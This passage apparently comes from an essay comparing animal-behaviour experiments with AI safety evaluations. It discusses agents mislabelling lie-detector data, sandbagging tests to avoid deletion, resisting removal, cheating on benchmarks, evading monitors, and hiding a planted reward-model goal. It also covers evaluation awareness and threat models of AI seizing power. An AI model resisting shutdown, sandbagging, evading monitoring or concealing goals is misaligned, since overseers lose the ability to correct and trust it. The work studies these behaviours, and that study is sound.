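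By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the highest rate, behaved almost the same whichever feature the researchers altered. These changes therefore reveal little about its motives.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios that required the same decision but differed in who or what would bear the cost:

| Decision | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% mislabelled | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% mislabelled |
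| Answer a short knowledge test | A high score leads to deletion: deliberate wrong answers in 24% of runs | The score has no such consequence: 5% of runs |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Only the agent loses anything: resisted in 10% of runs | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes: 54% of runs |
| Carry out a cost cut | The cut removes the agent: resisted in 51% of runs | The cut removes an ordinary tool: 64% of runs |

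The lie detector gives the best evidence that agents sometimes act to protect themselves, because both versions involve monitoring and only the target of the monitoring changes. The knowledge test is harder to interpret because, like DeepSeek R1, an agent might take a penalty for high scores as a sign that its users want a low score.

The cost-cut test is similar to the control with desserts. Agents resisted at least as often when the cut would remove an ordinary tool, so their resistance to being removed themselves may have little to do with survival. An experimenter who had tested only the version that removes the agent would have found resistance in half the runs and could easily have mistaken it for an attempt to survive.

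### How much of the criticism remains

The 2026 studies address Summerfield and colleagues' complaints about reliance on anecdotes and lack of controls fairly well. They report how often misbehaviour occurs and how that rate differs when one thing is changed. Järviniemi and colleagues also published their questions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

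Researchers have made less progress on theory. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they did not manage to spell out what the models believed about their situation or what outcomes they were pursuing, so they couldn't test one such account against another. Marken's target-tracking experiment was more informative here because each rival goal implied a particular pattern of mouse movements. We can't use an odds ratio for a conflict of goals to predict what a model would do in a situation unlike the ones the researchers tested.

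Some of the terminology has improved. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid calling behaviour "misaligned" when they don't know its cause. "Self-preservation" is a worse choice of term, because Zhang and colleagues' definition includes an agent that refuses to delete a clinic's only notes.

Contrived scenarios also remain a problem. OpenAI's incidents largely avoid it because they happened during ordinary work, but a single incident has no control and can't show how often the behavior occurs. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. It could also restart copies of each agent from just before the incident and check whether the same instruction leads them to weaken things unrelated to monitoring as often as they weaken monitoring.

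## 2025 and 2026: Models that recognise tests, and evidence from inside them

A restarted copy of one of OpenAI's agents might behave differently from the original if it recognised the replay as a test. Tinbergen didn't have this problem when he moved pine cones, because wasps don't recognise experiments. A language model may have been trained on text about AI safety tests, and it may respond to the test rather than to the disturbance.

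Some animals also behave differently when watched. Scrub jays hide food and steal from one another. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that jays that had hidden food in front of another jay tended to move it later, when alone. Jays that had hidden it in private tended to leave it, as did jays that had never stolen food, even if they had been watched. Emery and Clayton could observe both conditions because the jays were reacting to a rival bird rather than to the experimenters. A language model that responds to signs of a test is reacting to the experimenters, so researchers need records of its ordinary work to learn how it behaves when those signs are absent.

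### How often models notice

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes an early case in which Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

Newer models show signs of knowing they are being tested more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates based on what models wrote in their chains of thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the rates Anthropic reported for its own models.

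| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | 36% |
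| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | 43% |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable. Anthropic counts only transcripts in which readouts from inside the model connect its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, whether or not it mentioned a test. OpenAI's figures miss any awareness that a model didn't write down. They can also include mistaken suspicions, since models showed evaluation awareness 0.76% of the time in the real tasks from which OpenAI built its simulations.

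Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because test awareness was so common and there were only a few days for testing. As cheema complains, Anthropic's figures don't show how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

### What recognising a test changes

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared tests in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task with similar moments in real use. All six OpenAI models they studied did worse in the tests, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

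The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. A model that mistakes the test for one of persistence, for example, might push on past a warning that the researchers wanted it to respect. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

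peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports an experiment with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work tentative.

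These results are compatible, because the added line also hints at the purpose of the test. An experimenter could replace it with a line about a benchmark that measures code speed. If Fable 5.2 still cheated less, mentioning a test would be enough to change its behaviour. If it went back to cheating, the hint about behaviour had probably reduced the cheating.

Recognising a test can also give a model new ways to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

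A model may also do something harmful because it thinks its surroundings are simulated. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes noticed real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers went out of bounds after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

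OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, by analogy with tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game. The company warns that models may stop writing such reasoning down. In one OpenAI evaluation, Astra sometimes cut its chain of thought disproportionately short after learning that a monitor was reading it.

If evaluation awareness is equally common in two versions of a scenario, a difference in behaviour between them needs another explanation. But awareness is a confound if the disturbance itself makes the scenario look like a test. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If a threat of deletion raises suspicion from 20% to 60% of runs, misbehaviour falls from 16% to 8%. The threat seems to have improved the agent's behaviour, but the fall is due entirely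 to the agent suspecting a test more often. Researchers should therefore report how often the agent suspected a test in each version.

OpenAI tried to rule out test awareness as the reason Astra behaved better than Sol in simulated coding work. When it left out tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is useful evidence, but the filter can't remove tasks on which Astra suspected a test without mentioning it.

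### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI checked how realistic its simulated coding work was by showing another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had been unable to tell them apart.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter information about specific tests and oversight methods out of models' training text. Cam acknowledges that the case for this still rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering also couldn't stop a capable model from noticing that an email address is fake.

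Researchers can also try to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers this method. The method resembles Runkel's use of cardboard to hide either the hand or the knot, because it blocks one source of information and leaves the rest alone. A fair comparison would also suppress an unrelated representation, since any interference with a model's internals might make it behave oddly.

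### The test that nobody can run

Even a perfectly realistic test has to be safe to run, so it can't give a system a real chance to take control. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compares AI developers to Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him. They show their contempt once he has lost his power. Developers now decide which systems to modify, shut down or release. A system that behaves well while they have that power might behave differently if it could take control permanently.

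Karnofsky distinguishes this from the problem of catching a subject who hides misconduct, which he names after the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Better detection would have caught Armstrong earlier because he was already doping, but it would have helped Lear less if his daughters' contempt appeared only once they had power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". People who rely on an AI system's motives for their safety are trusting it to refuse options that could lead to catastrophe. The only direct test is to offer it a real chance to seize power, and if it accepted and succeeded, they couldn't correct the mistake and try again. The evidence therefore has to come from situations that are safe to test, which become scarcer as systems become more capable. A system good enough at manipulation, for instance, may be dangerous even to talk to.

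Carlsmith also gives some reasons for optimism. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. He also points out that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt, and that an AI system has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will meet, which are far fewer than those we can imagine.

The example of Bob shows that people can reasonably trust someone in an untested situation. But Carlsmith's confidence in Bob draws on wide experience of how friends behave, including friends who had the chance to kill. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that could seize power. The moon landing is a better comparison, though its engineers could rely on well-understood physics and didn't have to worry about being deceived.

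Experimenters can test an AI system by offering it a fake chance to seize power, but the test works only if the system can't tell the fake from a real chance. They also need to offer many fakes before the system has any real chances. If the system takes every chance, real or fake, with the same tiny probability, and 5% of the chances it meets are fake, its first attempt will be on a real one 95% of the time.

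### Thousands of identical subjects

AI researchers can run large numbers of trials because they can restart a model from exactly the same state as often as they like. But a wasp that has found her cricket moved four times has been changed by the experience. Carlsmith argues that researchers are in a much stronger position with AI systems than with people, partly because other AI systems can do much of the work.

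In its simulated coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, and had both Sol and Astra continue from there. Astra's continuations were flagged for serious misbehaviour on 34 tasks and Sol's on 73. A field study of 31 wasps would be too small to measure behaviour this rare.

There are still limits to what many runs can establish. If an agent never misbehaves in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n, because an agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

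(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05

Ten thousand clean runs therefore put the rate below about 0.03%. If the system met ten million similar situations in use, it might still misbehave in up to 3,000 of them. The calculation doesn't apply to different kinds of situations, such as a real chance to seize power.

Copies of one model also share its quirks, so testing a thousand copies is more like testing one wasp a thousand times than testing a thousand wasps once each. To find the kind of variation that Brockmann saw among wasps, researchers need to test models that were trained differently.

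### Reading a model's map

AI researchers who have the model itself can also examine all of its internal states. They often do this with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on the model that walked to a goal square and sometimes fetched useless keys.

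The researchers used one probe to reconstruct the grid, square by square, from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe got around 70% of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but captured the walls poorly. The researchers treated the reconstructed map as an estimate of the model's beliefs about the grid. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

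If so, many of these mistakes came from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, and behaviour alone couldn't distinguish the two. But there are only four directions, so some wrong moves would match the map by chance. The map also predicted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%), which is odd if the map shows what the model believed. The researchers suspect this is because they used only the most likely position for the model and the goal, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map predicted moves better than the real grid did, but this also allowed more moves to count as correct.

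Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. The map became harder to read after reasoning, so the model may replace general information about the grid with information about what to do next.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once. Replacing it at the places where the probes had read the map didn't change the moves. So the study shows that the map is readable there, but not that it guides the model's moves.

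A probe can also infer an agent's goal from its situation rather than detect a goal represented inside the agent. *Searching for Goals* trained probes to predict the current goal of an agent in a survival game similar to Minecraft. The probes did well, but so did probes given only the agent's screen, since a player's situation usually makes the next sensible goal obvious. Attempts to steer the agent using what the probes had found failed.

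The researchers had more success with the agent's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights were enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copies. They think the transferred weights strengthened existing reflexes, and they found no sign of a general goal mechanism that they could redirect to any target.

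### Searching for a planted goal

The best way to find out whether such methods can uncover a goal is to try them on a model whose goal someone already knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, another AI system that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude a hidden goal of pleasing reward models:

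1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these errors.
3. They trained it not to admit why it did so.

They then checked whether Claude had learned the goal or only 47 separate habits. Claude also exploited the five errors they had held back from training, and new ones that they described during the test. Nothing connected these behaviours except the belief that reward models would score them highly. This is a well-designed perturbation experiment because it changes what a reward model would score highly and shows that Claude's behaviour changes with it.

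Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. After exploring freely, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain it and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. They talked to the model, tricked it into writing supposedly private notes, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's internal activity into concepts that people can often interpret. With these methods they found the small part of the training data that described the errors, from which they could get the whole list. The team that failed had no access to the training data.

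Only one team lacked the data, so we can't tell how much that contributed to its failure. But the result fits a difficulty that perturbation experiments have had since the first ones on animals, which is that the experimenter has to suspect a goal before designing a test for it. An auditor who suspects that a model wants to please reward models can easily invent a new reward-model preference and see whether the model adopts it. But without the data, an auditor who sees chocolate in a sushi recipe has little reason to think of reward models.

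Marks and colleagues also got hints from the model itself by having it write both sides of a conversation. The imaginary user sometimes asked about the invented research on reward models, while the assistant, the only role they had trained to keep the secret, usually avoided the subject.

The game was probably easier than a real audit. Marks notes that training on documents that discuss the errors may have made it easier for the model to state its goal. Given an empty prompt, the model mentioned the errors in 2.4% of the texts it wrote. A real model's unwanted goal might come from rewards spread over millions of tasks, with no document that describes it.

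### The Donkey Kong transistors

Work in neuroscience suggests that complete access to a system can reveal less than expected. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from brain research to a simulation of a 1970s chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They could record everything in the chip, and engineers already knew how it worked.

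In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study damage to parts of a brain. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, even though they carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that aren't specific to any game. Someone who didn't know the chip might wrongly conclude that it had transistors specifically for Donkey Kong. The other methods also found patterns in the data but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

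The same caution applies to the weights that made an agent hunt cows. They changed what the agent did, but that doesn't show that they represent a desire for cows. But an auditor doesn't need to understand everything a model computes. Three teams found that a model adds chocolate because it expects a high score, and knowing that may be enough to predict its behaviour.

Jonas and Kording's approach is also worth copying. Like Marks and colleagues, they tested their methods on a system they already understood, so they could see when the methods failed. In a harder auditing game, researchers would plant a goal through rewards alone, with no documents describing it, and test whether auditors could still find it from the model's behaviour and internal states.
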